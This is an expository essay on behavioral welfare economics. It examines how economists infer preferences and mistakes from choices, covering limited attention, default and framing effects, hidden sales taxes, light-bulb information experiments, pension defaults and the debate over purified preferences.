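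If the patient is awake, Bleichrodt and colleagues would rather have the doctor interview her, point out the inconsistencies and let her reconsider than rely on a formula. They propose corrected utilities for when this is impossible. But a standard probability weight may not fit her. Bleichrodt and Pinto suggest that the subjects in a later study may have overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. If this patient's weight for a 50 per cent chance were 0.46 rather than 0.42, the doctor should reject the treatment after all.

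In making the correction, the doctor also overrules a choice we can predict with some confidence. The patient was indifferent at 50 per cent, so she would surely turn down the same gamble at 45 per cent if she were awake. The doctor accepts it for her because he believes she underweights the chance of living longer. He can't tell from her answer alone whether he is right, because a patient who valued ten years at 0.50 and made no error would have given the same answer.

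## What choices can and cannot reveal about mistakes

A planner who ranks options with P*, the unambiguous choice relation, doesn't need a theory of how people misjudge probabilities or prices, but he can get a person's ranking backwards. Suppose a shopper would prefer y to x but never notices y because it is always on the bottom shelf. She takes x whenever both are available, so P* ranks x above y. This is worse than leaving the two unranked, because the appeal of P* is that it ranks options only where choices give clear guidance.

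### Working out what a shopper noticed

In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) try to infer from a person's choices both what she prefers and what she notices. In their model, she has one consistent ranking of the options and chooses the best one she notices. If her attention could vary in any way, her choices would reveal nothing about her preferences, since she might have noticed only the option she chose. They therefore assume that removing an option she doesn't notice has no effect on what else she notices.

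This is true of someone who reads only the first page of search results, because deleting a result from the second page leaves the first unchanged. It is also true of someone who decides sensibly which options are worth inspecting, since removing an option she was going to ignore gives her no reason to inspect a different one.

Now suppose she takes x from a set, but takes something else when y is no longer there.

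1. If she hadn't noticed y, removing it would have left her attention unchanged, and she would still have taken x. So she noticed y.
2. She noticed y and took x, so she prefers x to y.

The economist can then link these comparisons. If she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z.

This rule can contradict P*. In an example adapted from Masatlioglu and colleagues, who use letters instead of cereals, a supermarket sells granola, muesli, oats and cornflakes, which a customer ranks in that order from best to worst. She visits only the first aisle, which holds two products. The manager puts oats and cornflakes there whenever he has them. Muesli and cornflakes come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and he puts granola in the first aisle only if there is room after he has placed everything else.

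The customer never buys muesli when cornflakes are in stock, because the muesli is then in the other aisle. P* therefore ranks cornflakes above muesli, although she likes muesli better. The rule ranks the two correctly. With all four cereals in stock, she buys oats. When the cornflakes run out, muesli moves into the first aisle and she buys that instead, so under the rule she prefers oats to cornflakes. When the oats run out too, granola takes their place and she buys the granola, so she prefers muesli to oats. She therefore prefers muesli to cornflakes.

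Bernheim and Rangel would let the planner prune every choice in which he knows that she overlooked something. This removes the wrong ranking without revealing the right one, because she didn't see both muesli and cornflakes in any of the remaining choices. The planner could infer a ranking from how she ranks each against oats, but only by assuming that her preferences are transitive, and P* need not be transitive. Otherwise he has to show her the two boxes side by side and see which she chooses.

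The rule works only when choices are inconsistent. The shopper who never sees the bottom shelf takes x whether or not y is there, so removing y reveals nothing. As Masatlioglu and colleagues point out, choices that all satisfy the weak axiom don't show whether someone considered every option or noticed only the ones she took. So in the simplest case of an unnoticed option, P* ranks x and y wrongly, and the limited-attention model can't rank them.

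### One set of choices, two explanations

Even inconsistent choices can have several explanations. The pattern of choices in Bernheim and Rangel's Example 1, which Masatlioglu and colleagues also consider, can be explained in two ways.

| Options | She chooses | What she overlooks if she ranks them c, a, b | What she overlooks if she ranks them a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | a | nothing | nothing |
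| {b, c} | b | c | nothing |
| {a, c} | c | nothing | a |
| {a, b, c} | a | c | nothing |

Both explanations fit all four choices, and both satisfy the assumption about attention. A planner who has to give her one of the three should pick c if the first explanation is true and a if the second is. Option a is better than b under both, and this is the only comparison the rule makes. P* also ranks b above c, which is wrong if c is her favourite.

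Even the conclusion that she prefers a to b depends on the assumption about attention. Masatlioglu and colleagues mention a model by Lleras and others, in which a person who notices an option among many also notices it when some of the others are removed. She took a from all three options, so she must have noticed it there and also in {a, c}, where she took c. She therefore prefers c to a. But we can no longer conclude that she prefers a to b, because she may have overlooked b each time she took a.

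Her choices fit both assumptions, so they can't show which is correct, but other evidence might. Caplin and Dean, for instance, study models that use both a person's final choice and a record of what she would take if she suddenly had to stop searching.

### Whether passing a test is enough

Despite these difficulties, many economists think that welfare analysis needs a model of how people decide. *Welfare economics and bounded rationality* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) compares analysis with and without such a model and argues for using one, though it acknowledges some problems. Applied researchers increasingly work this way. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes studies that model both people's welfare and what leads them to decide unwisely.

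The supermarket example gives a good reason to agree. A planner who applies P* to all of the customer's purchases is also using a model of her attention, and a bad one, because he is in effect assuming that she has seen the muesli.

Bernheim says that Manzini and Mariotti's earlier work proposed a way to choose among models. Under this proposal, economists would formulate a model that choices could contradict, work out its implications for welfare, and rely on them until choices do contradict it. The limited-attention model can be tested this way, and it fails if its rule for inferring preferences ever produces a cycle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x.

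Bernheim objects that a model can pass every such test and still be wrong about welfare, because a rival model with different implications may pass the same tests. In one of Manzini and Mariotti's own models, a person first eliminates whole categories of options and then takes the one she prefers from the rest. Suppose a diner offered chips, fish and salad rules out everything fried and then picks the fish over the salad. An economist could treat the first step as a psychological quirk and only the second as her preference, or could treat her aversion to fried food as a preference too. The two versions predict the same meals but have different implications for whether she would be better off with the chips.

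The beta-delta model of impatience has the same problem. Economists often assume that δ reflects what a person values and that β is an irrational pull towards the present. Bernheim points out that one could instead assume that she truly discounts every period by βδ, and that an irrational anxiety about the distant future makes her give too much weight to periods beyond the next one. No choice she could make would show which account is right, but the two can disagree about what is best for her. In the earlier example of the impatient chooser, 10 units in period 3 are worth 8.1 units in period 1 on the first account and 5.184 on the second. If she can have 7 units in period 1 instead, she should wait on the first account and take the 7 on the second.

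Bernheim doubts that we can choose between models by testing them on many people and keeping the one that fits everybody. He argues that different people may decide in different ways, and that two models which differ only in what they label a preference will always fit the same people. He also doubts that brain scans would help. McClure and colleagues found that immediate and delayed rewards activate different regions of the brain, but activity in the region that responds to immediate rewards could be a sign of temptation, or activity in the other a sign of excessive worry about the future.

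Kőszegi and Rabin, who use bets to detect false beliefs, accept that inferring welfare from choices requires added assumptions. In their example, Norma always shares money with her friend out of guilt, so her choices, though perfectly consistent, can't show that she would be better off with all of it. A similar result holds for machines that learn values from behaviour.

Some such assumptions are hard to reject. If we seriously allowed that people might always choose what they like least, we could reverse any theory of their welfare. Bernheim agrees that most economists would happily rule this out, but he asks what else they should rule out, given that we can't learn this from choices.

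I would not extend this doubt equally to every model.

Whether the customer saw the muesli is a factual question that a camera in the aisle could settle. No comparable evidence would show whether impatience is an error or part of what someone values. Bernheim himself accepts evidence other than choices in limited circumstances, and evidence of what a person noticed is one of the better candidates for this.

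### The same sales, different losses

Mistaking inattention for preference can also distort estimates of how much a policy harms people. In *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, Patel (2025) models consumers who all value a good equally but ignore it when its price exceeds a limit that differs from person to person.

Suppose that 60 per cent of consumers buy a good at $4 and 40 per cent buy it at $6, and that sales fall steadily to zero at $10. On the usual reading, everyone considers the good, and the values they place on it are spread evenly from $0 to $10. If the price rises from $4 to $6, the 40 per cent who keep buying lose $2 each. The 20 per cent who stop buying valued the good at between $4 and $6, so they lose $1 each on average. The average loss across all consumers is $1.

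The same sales could come from consumers who all value the good at $10 but have limits spread evenly from $0 to $10. Those who keep buying still lose $2 each. But those who stop were getting something worth $10 for $4, so they lose $6 each. The average loss across all consumers is $2.

Patel shows that this happens more generally. Any sales data that fit a standard model with full attention, varied tastes and no effect of income on demand also fit the model with price limits. If consumers do have price limits, the standard model understates their losses from a price rise. If some consumers would consider the good at any price, the lowest price at which nobody buys it equals its value to all of them. In the example above, that price is only a minimum for that value, because nobody considers the good above $10, whatever it is worth to them.

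Economists can estimate welfare from ordinary sales data, without surveys or experiments, if they make the strong assumption that consumers share the same tastes. Patel thinks that real consumers probably differ in both tastes and attention, and that it will often be hard to tell which explains their purchases.

### Learning from people who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, assume less about how mistakes arise, but try to learn only the proportion of people who prefer each option. They study choices between two options under two frames, or ancillary conditions. In one of their examples, an internet company wants to use its customers' data for advertising, either unless a customer opts out or only if she opts in. Suppose, with slightly different figures from theirs, that 70 per cent of customers share their data under the opt-out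 policy and 40 per cent under the opt-in policy.

Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

- The policy doesn't change which option a customer prefers.
- Which policy a customer faces is unrelated to how she would choose, as when the company assigns policies at random.
- A customer who would make the same choice under both policies prefers what she chooses.
- The policy moves people only towards the default, so nobody would opt in under one policy but opt out under the other.

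Each customer faces only one policy, but anyone who chooses against the default must be a consistent chooser. Under the opt-in policy, 40 per cent share their data although the default is not to, so they would share it under either policy. Under the opt-out policy, 30 per cent refuse although the default is to share, so they would refuse under either policy. Since the two groups are comparable, both figures apply to the whole population. The remaining 30 per cent follow whichever default they face.

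Among the consistent 70 per cent, 40 out of 70, or about 57 per cent, prefer to share. All, some or none of the people who follow the default might prefer to share, so the proportion of the whole population who prefer to share is between 40 and 70 per cent.

To apply P* to each customer, a planner would need to know what that customer would choose under both policies. The planner would then have a ranking for the 70 per cent who are consistent, but not for the rest. Goldin and Reck need only one choice from each person. They leave open whether to go beyond the 57 per cent figure, and someone who doubts that people who follow the default have any relevant preference can stop there.

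The fourth assumption matters a great deal. If some customers dislike being steered and always do the opposite of the default, they would share under the opt-in policy and refuse under the opt-out policy, and the calculation would wrongly count them as consistent under both. Up to 30 per cent of customers could be like this. If so, only 10 per cent would certainly prefer to share, and the proportion in the whole population could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent. The figure for consistent choosers is less sensitive to this problem, because removing the same number of people from the 40 per cent and the 30 per cent can only raise the proportion who prefer to share. That proportion is therefore at least 57 per cent.

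### Narrowing the range

To narrow the range from 40 to 70 per cent, researchers need to know how the preferences of people who follow the default compare with everyone else's. If the two groups have the same preferences, the true figure is 57 per cent. But people may follow the default because they don't much care about the outcome. If customers who dislike sharing tend to feel more strongly than those who like it, they will be more likely to choose for themselves and will be overrepresented in the consistent group. The true figure is then between 57 and 70 per cent.

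Researchers can also compare people with similar characteristics. Suppose half the customers are young, and 80 per cent of them share under the opt-out policy and 60 per cent under the opt-in policy. Among the older half, 60 per cent share under opt-out and 20 per cent under opt-in. By the same calculation, 75 per cent of consistent young customers prefer to share, but only 33 per cent of consistent older ones do. If people who follow the default have the same preferences as consistent choosers of their own age, about 54 per cent of the whole population prefer to share. This assumption is more plausible than the one behind the 57 per cent figure, but it fails if, among people of the same age, those who care less about privacy are more likely to follow the default.

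Goldin and Reck also suggest finding something that makes people less likely to follow the default without changing what they want, such as a simpler form or more time to decide. Suppose the company gives a simpler form to randomly chosen customers, and 55 per cent of them share under the opt-out policy and 45 per cent under the opt-in policy. Then 45 per cent always share, 45 per cent always refuse and only 10 per cent follow the default, so the range narrows to between 45 and 55 per cent.

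The simpler form also reveals the preferences of some customers who used to follow the default. It raises the proportion who always share by 5 percentage points and the proportion who always refuse by 15, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers prefer to share. The earlier figure of 57 per cent is outside the new range, which means people who followed the default were less keen on sharing than those who chose for themselves.

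None of these methods can detect an error that affects people in the same way under both frames. Goldin and Reck give an example that combines defaults with impatience. Suppose a person with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.9 can have $80 today or $100 one period later. The later payment is worth $72 to her today, so she takes the $80 whichever option is the default. If β is an error, the later payment is really worth $90 and she has chosen badly, but she still counts as a consistent chooser who prefers the $80. The same problem arises with the shopper who never sees the bottom shelf.

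Researchers could learn more by also observing choices people make well in advance. They could remove the effect of the default from the immediate and advance choices separately, then use the remaining difference between the two sets of choices to estimate β and δ. They would still have to decide whether β reflects a mistake.

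## Applied studies of taxes, light bulbs and pension defaults

To help identify mistakes, several applied studies use the choices people make when their options are clear as a benchmark for those they make when their options are unclear. An economist who follows Bernheim and Rangel would call this pruning the unclear choices, while one who believes in latent preferences would say that the clear choices reveal them. If the remaining choices are consistent, both economists reach the same answer, so Bernheim treats the search for latent preferences as a special case of his own method.

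The benchmark depends on the assumption that the clear condition only clarifies the choice. If it also changes what people want, the researcher is favouring one set of their preferences over another.

### A sales tax missing from the price tag

Most American shops leave sales tax out of the shelf price and add it at the till. In *Salience and Taxation*, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009) tested whether shoppers take the tax into account. For three weeks in 2006, they attached tags showing the price with tax to about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket, where the tax was 7.375 per cent. They compared sales of these products with those of other toiletries in the same aisles and with sales in two similar stores nearby.

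Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6 per cent relative to the others. A price rise as large as the tax would have reduced them by about 11.7 per cent, so the tags had roughly 65 per cent of that effect. This suggests that shoppers normally respond to the tax as if it were 35 per cent of its true size. The evidence from one store is inconclusive. When Chetty and colleagues repeated one version of the analysis on thousands of combinations of stores, weeks and products, about 7 per cent showed at least as large a fall in the quantity sold.

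The tags might also have put people off for some other reason, such as a dislike of aisles full of extra labels. The new tags were clearly informative, though. In a test, 75 per cent of students using them worked out the bill for two products to within 25 cents, compared with 18 per cent using the ordinary tags.

Chetty and colleagues therefore also studied beer sales in American states from 1970 to 2003, without added labels. The shelf price of beer includes excise tax but not sales tax. Averaged across their estimates, a 1 per cent price rise caused by excise tax reduced beer consumption by 0.84 per cent, while the same rise caused by sales tax reduced it by 0.03 per cent. Sales tax also raises the price of many other goods, but even allowing for this, people responded to it as if it were about 6 per cent of its true size.

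Shoppers know about the tax. Chetty and colleagues asked 91 people entering the supermarket which of eight products were taxable, and the median shopper got seven right. They seem to forget the tax when choosing, which is a good reason to correct their choices. A receipt shows what each product cost with tax, and few people would claim that a dollar of tax matters less to them than a dollar of price.

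### What the hidden tax costs

To calculate the effect on welfare, Chetty and colleagues assume that the way a shop displays the tax affects the shopper only by changing what she buys, and that she chooses what is best for her when the tag shows the full price. They describe the second assumption in Bernheim and Rangel's terms, as a decision to discard the choices she makes when the tag leaves out the tax.

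Suppose a shopper buys 10 − q units of a good when the tag shows a full price of $q. The good costs $4 to produce and sells for $4, so she buys 6 units. The government then adds a $2 tax at the till. She would buy 4 units if the tag included the tax, but she responds to only half of the tax and buys 5.

Her choices when the price is clear show that the sixth unit was worth about $4.50 to her. It would have cost $4 to produce, so the tax destroys $0.50 of value. The rest of her loss goes to the government as revenue. In general, if her income doesn't affect her demand for the good, the value destroyed is

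½ × (θt)² × s,

where t is the tax, θ is the share of it she responds to, and s is the number of units by which her demand falls when the posted price rises by $1. Here that is ½ × (0.5 × 2)² × 1 = $0.50.

The textbook method assumes that the buyer noticed the whole tax, so it treats the one-unit fall in her purchases as her full response to a $2 price rise. It puts the loss at ½ × 2 × 1 = $1. With the supermarket estimate of θ = 0.35, this method would put the loss at almost three times its true size.

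A planner who counts both the choices made when prices are clear and those made when part of the price is hidden gets a range for the loss. When $2 of the price is hidden until the till, the shopper acts as if each unit cost $1 less than it does. Taken at face value, those choices mean that each unit is worth $1 more to her, so the sixth is worth $5.50 rather than $4.50. The loss is then between $0.50 and $1.50. If the planner assumes that she chooses well when prices are clear, the loss is $0.50.

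The formula changes if the shopper's income affects how much of the good she wants. Chetty and colleagues imagine someone who ignores the tax on a car and then has to spend less on food. If she had noticed the tax, she would have bought a cheaper car and eaten better. The tax therefore harms her by more than the revenue it raises, even though car sales don't change.

The loss also depends on how much attention varies between shoppers. Suppose half the shoppers in the example respond to the whole tax and the other half ignore it. The average response is still half the tax, but the loss is $2 for each attentive shopper and nothing for the others, so it averages $1 instead of $0.50. In *Attention Variation and Welfare*, Taubinsky and Rees-Jones show that such differences increase the efficiency cost of taxes in general, and they ran an online shopping experiment with 2,998 people to assess by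 how much. Using a single average for attention, like the one from the supermarket, may therefore understate the loss.

### Light bulbs before and after information

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) observe the same people before and after giving them information, so that they don't have to rely on a single average. They recruited 1,533 Americans from a nationally representative online panel. Each participant had $10 to spend and chose between one energy-efficient fluorescent bulb and four incandescent bulbs at 15 combinations of prices.

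A randomly selected 70 per cent then read that eight years of light would cost $16 with fluorescent bulbs and $56 with incandescent ones, including electricity, and answered a question about the difference. The others read about bulb sales and the number of bulbs in American buildings. Everyone then made choices at the 15 price combinations. Some of the informed group had skipped the first round, so that the researchers could check whether people were just repeating their earlier answers. The researchers carried out one randomly selected choice for each person, so the choices had real consequences.

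On average, the information raised the amount people would pay to have the fluorescent bulb instead of the incandescents by $2.30. When both packages cost $4, it increased the share choosing the fluorescent bulb by 12 percentage points, to about 77 per cent.

Allcott and Taubinsky discard the uninformed choices, treat the average change in valuation as a measure of people's error, and use it to evaluate a subsidy for fluorescent bulbs. The first dollar of subsidy leads 12.6 per cent of buyers to switch. Before the information, these buyers valued the fluorescent bulb at about $0.50 less than the incandescents, but information raises the valuation of people like them by $2.11. Each therefore gains $1.61 by switching, or $0.20 averaged over all packages sold. Larger subsidies attract people who like incandescents more, and beyond $3 the extra losses exceed the extra gains.

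A ban on incandescents also affects the 4.3 per cent of buyers who refused the fluorescent bulb even when it was $10 cheaper. Allcott and Taubinsky assume that these people value it at $15 less than the incandescents. If only $1.77 of that is error, a ban costs each of them the remaining $13.23, or $0.57 averaged over all packages, which is more than the $0.13 gained from everyone else. The $15 is a guess, but a ban still reduces welfare, by $0.34 per package, if the figure is $12.

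The table below compares these results with those we get by trusting the choices people made before they received the information. All figures are per package sold and exclude pollution.

| Choices the planner trusts | $3 subsidy | Ban on incandescents |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the information** | −$0.21 | −$1.07 |
| **After the information** | +$0.26 | −$0.44 |

Judged by the earlier choices, the subsidy can only do harm, because it leads people to accept a bulb they value at less than its extra cost. A planner who trusts neither set of choices over the other therefore can't say whether the subsidy helps buyers, but can say that a ban harms them overall, because that is true under both sets.

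The informed choices may still be mistaken. Many people who had just read that the fluorescent bulb would save them $40 valued the two packages almost equally. It is unlikely that they disliked fluorescent light by just enough to cancel the savings. They may have expected to break the bulb early, in which case they were right to ignore most of the savings, or they may have given too little weight to savings that arrive a few dollars at a time.

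Allcott and Taubinsky estimate that about 38 per cent of the informed group belong to this unexplained cluster. If these people really valued the fluorescent bulb at $7.66 more than the incandescents, the ban would raise welfare by $1.22 per package. But to reach that conclusion, the planner has to overrule people who have already seen the facts about electricity costs, and so needs some other reason to think that they undervalue future savings.

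In a second experiment, Allcott and Taubinsky's assistants enrolled 1,087 shoppers at four home-improvement stores. They showed a random half the running costs of each type of bulb, based on how much the shopper expected to use it. They also gave a random half an extra 20 per cent off fluorescent bulbs. The discount raised the share of buyers choosing fluorescent bulbs by about 10 percentage points, while the information raised it by 0.4 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

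The stores already displayed information about energy use, so shoppers may have had less to learn. But a small change in sales doesn't prove that people's errors were small, because information can make someone value a bulb much more highly without leading them to buy it. In the online experiment, when prices were nearly equal, information affected sales about as much as a $0.94 price cut, although the average error among people on the margin was $2.11. The supermarket study also inferred the size of shoppers' errors from changes in sales, so its estimate could be wrong for the same reason.

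### Whether the information also persuaded people

Besides correcting people's beliefs, a comparison of $56 with $16 may lead them to infer which bulb the researchers want them to choose, or to pay more attention to running costs than to the quality of the light. If so, the informed choices also depend on context, and the planner needs a reason to prefer them to the uninformed ones.

Allcott and Taubinsky checked for this in several ways. They told half of the informed group about the drawbacks of fluorescent bulbs, which contain mercury and take time to warm up. The effect on this group's valuations was about $0.35 smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. They also asked participants what they thought the study was for, and the answers varied widely. Finally, they used a psychological scale to identify people who tend to adjust their behaviour to what others expect, and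 found no evidence that these people responded differently.

This is good evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, but weaker evidence that the information didn't exaggerate the importance of cost, because everyone in the informed group saw the savings in dollars and nobody saw a dollar value for the light. It is also unclear how much the information corrected people's beliefs. Only about 30 per cent of the informed group gave roughly the right figure for the savings afterwards, and the estimated effect on the average belief was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Allcott and Taubinsky regard the assumption that information only removes errors as a useful approximation, but also as perhaps the greatest weakness of the approach.

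### Describing the same payoff twice

Financial education raises the same problem. Bernheim (2015) warned that a course may change what people do through exhortation, deference to authority or social pressure, without helping them understand their options. Such a course could persuade people to save more than they would choose to if they understood the consequences.

*Evaluating Deliberative Competence* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi, 2022) tests for this by describing the same payoff in a complex way and a simple way, then comparing people's choices. For example, $10 invested at 6 per cent a day, compounded daily, grows to about $20 in 12 days. A student might give up $16 today for "$20 in 12 days", but only $12 for the investment. Both provide the same money on the same date, so impatience can't explain the difference. She has undervalued the investment by $4 because she didn't work out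 what it would pay.

Here the clear condition corrects almost only a factual mistake. A planner who kept both choices could conclude only that the payoff is worth between $12 and $16 to the person choosing. To settle on $16, he has to assume that she understands the payoff better when it is described simply, which is hard to dispute.

Ambuehl and colleagues used this method to compare two versions of a course, one with practice and feedback and one without. The two versions looked equally good judged by tests of financial literacy and by the direction in which people's choices changed. But only the version with practice and feedback reduced the average severity of people's errors.

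A course can change choices in the expected direction without improving them. Suppose Ann undervalues an investment that earns compound interest by $4, and Ben values it correctly. A lecturer tells them that compound interest is wonderful, and each raises their valuation by $4. Ann is now right, but Ben overvalues the investment by $4. Judged by the average valuation alone, the lecture seems to have corrected the undervaluation, but the average size of their errors is still $2. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2018) give a similar warning about short courses that rely heavily on rhetoric in *A Method for Evaluating the Quality of Financial Decision Making*, an earlier version of the study.

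The simple description doesn't remove every error. If the student's impatience is itself a mistake, even $16 is too low. Ambuehl and colleagues prove that their measure still has a formal welfare interpretation when people have other biases, including unknown ones. Researchers can therefore use the comparison to test whether a course reduces one kind of error without first determining the student's true preferences.

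### Pension defaults

A clear condition is much harder to find for pension contributions. Many American employers offer a retirement savings plan called a 401(k), with a default contribution rate that workers can change. The default strongly affects how much workers save. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015), in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, consider four possible reasons: the effort of changing the rate, procrastination, inattention, and anchoring on the default. They apply Bernheim and Rangel's method to a model of each.

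A worker's reason for staying at the default matters because the same behaviour can support opposite policies. Suppose a worker would gain $500 by contributing 6 per cent instead of nothing, but stays at the default of zero. If the planner trusts her decision, he must conclude that completing the form to change her contribution is at least $500 worth of trouble to her, so requiring her to complete it can't make her better off. But if she never noticed the default, he can disregard that decision. If the form is only $20 worth of trouble, requiring her to complete it leaves her $480 better off.

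An employer could find out whether a worker had noticed the default by asking what her contribution rate was. If she knew the rate and kept putting off changing it, the planner has to decide whether her impatience is a mistake. The planner could require every new worker to choose a rate instead of setting a default, but someone who gives too little weight to retirement might still choose too low a rate.

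Anchoring poses a different difficulty because a worker can understand the plan fully and still choose differently when the default changes. She might contribute 3 per cent when the default is zero and 5 per cent when the default is 6 per cent. If the planner keeps both choices, P* ranks neither rate above the other. An economist looking for her latent preference has to choose one rate, perhaps by assuming that she chooses best without a default. He cannot confirm that choice from a record such as a receipt or an electricity bill.

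Bernheim and colleagues find that almost any default can be optimal, depending on why workers keep the default and which choices the planner counts as evidence of their welfare. But they find fairly robust arguments for setting the default at either the highest contribution the employer will match or zero, and they identify the kinds of evidence that would help a planner choose between the two. The usual advice to enrol workers automatically at a positive rate therefore needs more support than the fact that most workers accept it.

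## Does correcting preferences assume a rational agent inside the person?

An economist who picks one pension contribution rate as the true preference of a worker whose choices follow the default is claiming that she has an underlying ranking of rates that the default doesn't affect. Infante and colleagues argue that he has no good reason to believe this. In their view, he is treating her as a perfectly consistent reasoner trapped inside an unreliable human mind.

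### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four premises.

1. Latent preferences are the person's own judgements.

Supporters of purification promise to make people better off by their own judgement, so a latent preference has to come from the person's own thinking, not from facts about her health or bank balance. This makes it hard to explain why latent preferences would be consistent. Prices can explain a consistent ranking of electricity tariffs, but no comparable outside fact determines how a cafeteria customer ranks cake and fruit.

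Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, replies that purified preferences can still serve as evidence of what is good for people if well-being is objective. This is a reasonable way to use preferences, but it weakens the original promise to defer to them, because a planner could overrule a person's preferences if he found better evidence of what is good for her.

2. Latent preferences do not depend on context.

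The cafeteria example showed that the planner needs this, but he needs it only for the options he wants to compare. A worker might have a settled view that saving 6 per cent is better than saving nothing, but no settled view on whether 6 per cent is better than 5. He could purify her preferences as far as her judgement goes and then stop. Many of the methods go further and produce a single figure for a winter of wear or for ten years of life.

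3. The person must have some way of reasoning that would produce such preferences.

If a person's judgements are her own, and nothing outside her makes them consistent, then something in her must be able to make them consistent. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this capacity the inner rational agent. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), their reply to Hausman, they agree that nobody believes in a small economist inside the skull. They mean that economists proceed as if people had one, and they use 'inner agent' only as a name for the assumed capacity.

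A better objection is that a correction doesn't have to be something the person could have produced. An editor can correct a sentence without assuming that the writer already had the right version in mind.

4. Economists do not say what this reasoning is.

Economists who correct preferences list what interferes with rational choice, such as limited attention and weak self-control, but they don't explain how a reasoner without these limits would arrive at a ranking of cake and fruit. The standard theory of choice doesn't explain this either, because its axioms specify which preferences are consistent, not how people form them. Infante and colleagues conclude that economists attribute the ranking to an error-free agent and treat ordinary psychology as a shell around it. On this view, inattention keeps information from the agent, limited ability introduces errors into its calculations, and weak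 self-control stops it from carrying out its decisions.

The charge of assuming a rational agent inside the person is unfair to some of the models. In Salant and Rubinstein's model of limited attention, a customer who notices both the cake and the salad takes the one she likes better. She makes that comparison herself, so nobody has to imagine flawless reasoning. The charge would apply to this model only if rearranging the dishes still changed her choice when she noticed both.

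### Autonomy and the psychological shell

Infante and colleagues find the inner agent most clearly in Hausman's reasons for distrusting nudges. In a 2010 paper, Hausman and Brynn Welch define autonomy as the control a person has over her own evaluations and choices. An employer can show a worker the figures on retirement saving and leave that control intact. But if he sets a high default saving rate because he knows she won't get round to changing it, he is using a flaw in her decision-making. Hausman and Welch say her action then reflects his tactics as well as her own evaluation, and that such methods risk "circumventing the individual's will".

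Infante and colleagues ask who this individual is. The real worker's psychology includes both her response to the figures and the inertia that keeps her at the default. If inertia bypasses her will, the will must belong to something that responds only to good arguments. It must also know which contribution rate it wants, because otherwise there would be no will to bypass.

Hausman and Welch don't need to go that far. A man can lose control of a decision because he is drunk, or because a friend has lied to him, and we can say so without supposing he would otherwise have a complete and consistent ranking of his options. A default could similarly reduce the worker's control by influencing her in a way she hasn't noticed and would resent, even if she has no settled view between 3 and 5 per cent. But on this milder reading, the planner can't infer from the loss of autonomy which rate she would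 have wanted. To infer that, he needs the stronger reading, which requires the inner agent.

### Why System 2 cannot play the part

Daniel Kahneman criticised a similar idea in a 1996 comment on the economist Charles Plott, arguing that rational choice needs a psychological explanation as much as error does. If the student named the same price for the mug as a seller and as a chooser, something in her mind, perhaps her memory of what mugs cost in the shops, would have to make the two answers match. Economists who explain only the gap between the two prices are assuming that people choose consistently unless psychology interferes.

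Defenders of preference correction might reply that psychology does supply a rational part of the mind. Many psychologists distinguish System 1, which is fast and automatic, from System 2, which is slow and reflective, and Thaler and Sunstein use the distinction to organise the evidence in *Nudge*. System 2 could then be the inner rational agent, and System 1 the psychological shell around it.

Infante and colleagues argue from evolution that there is no obvious reason to expect System 2 to work independently of System 1. System 1 is older, so it was probably able to guide reasonably successful behaviour on its own, and System 2 was added to it later. Kahneman himself describes System 1 as calling on System 2 when it runs into difficulty, which makes System 2 seem more like an adviser than a decision-maker.

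The evolutionary argument is suggestive at best, because a capacity that evolved late can take on new uses. People do long division slowly and deliberately, for example, and they usually get the same answer twice. But long division has a right answer. To serve as the inner agent, System 2 would have to arrive at one correct weighting of health against pleasure, and thinking slowly doesn't guarantee that one exists.

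Some economists have built models with two systems, such as Bernheim and Rangel's earlier model of addiction, in which a "cold" mode plans ahead and a "hot" mode responds automatically to cues. Infante and colleagues accept that this may suit a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit, or a former user who avoids places that might tempt him. They are more sceptical of Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who explain students' extreme caution about gambles in the laboratory by supposing that the typical student has deliberately restricted her own access to cash. The former user's precautions are evidence of a conflict that he recognises, but a student who wants $7 for her mug shows no sign of one.

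### Hausman's reply and the answer to it

Hausman divides the critique into three objections, which concern method, evidence and policy.

The objection about method is that psychology gives no basis for attributing purified preferences to people. Hausman agrees that there are no inner rational agents, but denies that purification needs them. His example is Joe, who cares about his health and appearance, sometimes goes on sugar binges, and deeply regrets them afterwards. Hausman thinks these facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit to cake if he were rational. An economist can infer this from what Joe cares about, believes and regrets, without any theory of an inner rational agent.

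Infante and colleagues respond by adding to Joe's story. Joe also thinks that small pleasures matter and that life has room for spontaneity as well as resolve. In front of the cake, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. Looking at his waistline in the mirror, he weighs it up again and regrets the cake. But if he had reached the counter with only enough money for the fruit, he might have regretted that too. Hausman has to explain why the Joe at the mirror represents the real Joe. Asking Joe which setting best represents his true self won't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is asked.

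Whether Hausman is right about a particular Joe depends partly on facts that an economist could check. Suppose Joe takes the cake at the counter while saying that he would be better off with the fruit. He then holds the same view at the counter as at the mirror but acts against it, which is ordinary weakness of will. If he instead sincerely changes his mind at the counter, his regret at the mirror is only half of the evidence, because his view at the counter is evidence too. Hausman's short description of Joe fits both cases.

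Hausman treats the difficulty of finding purified preferences as a practical one, and suggests experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues doubt that we know what an unbiased presentation is, and cite preference reversal. An experimenter can ask someone to choose between two options or to say how much money each is worth to her. Both methods look fair, but for some pairs they give opposite rankings. In the usual example, people choose a gamble with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, and then put a higher price on the second gamble. Better equipment won't remove this problem, because the experimenter doesn't know which result to call biased.

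Hausman also complains that Infante and colleagues concentrate too much on the Allais paradox, since the answers people usually give to it are rational under some theories of choice. He has a point, but if those answers are defensible, an economist who corrects them to fit expected utility theory has even more to justify.

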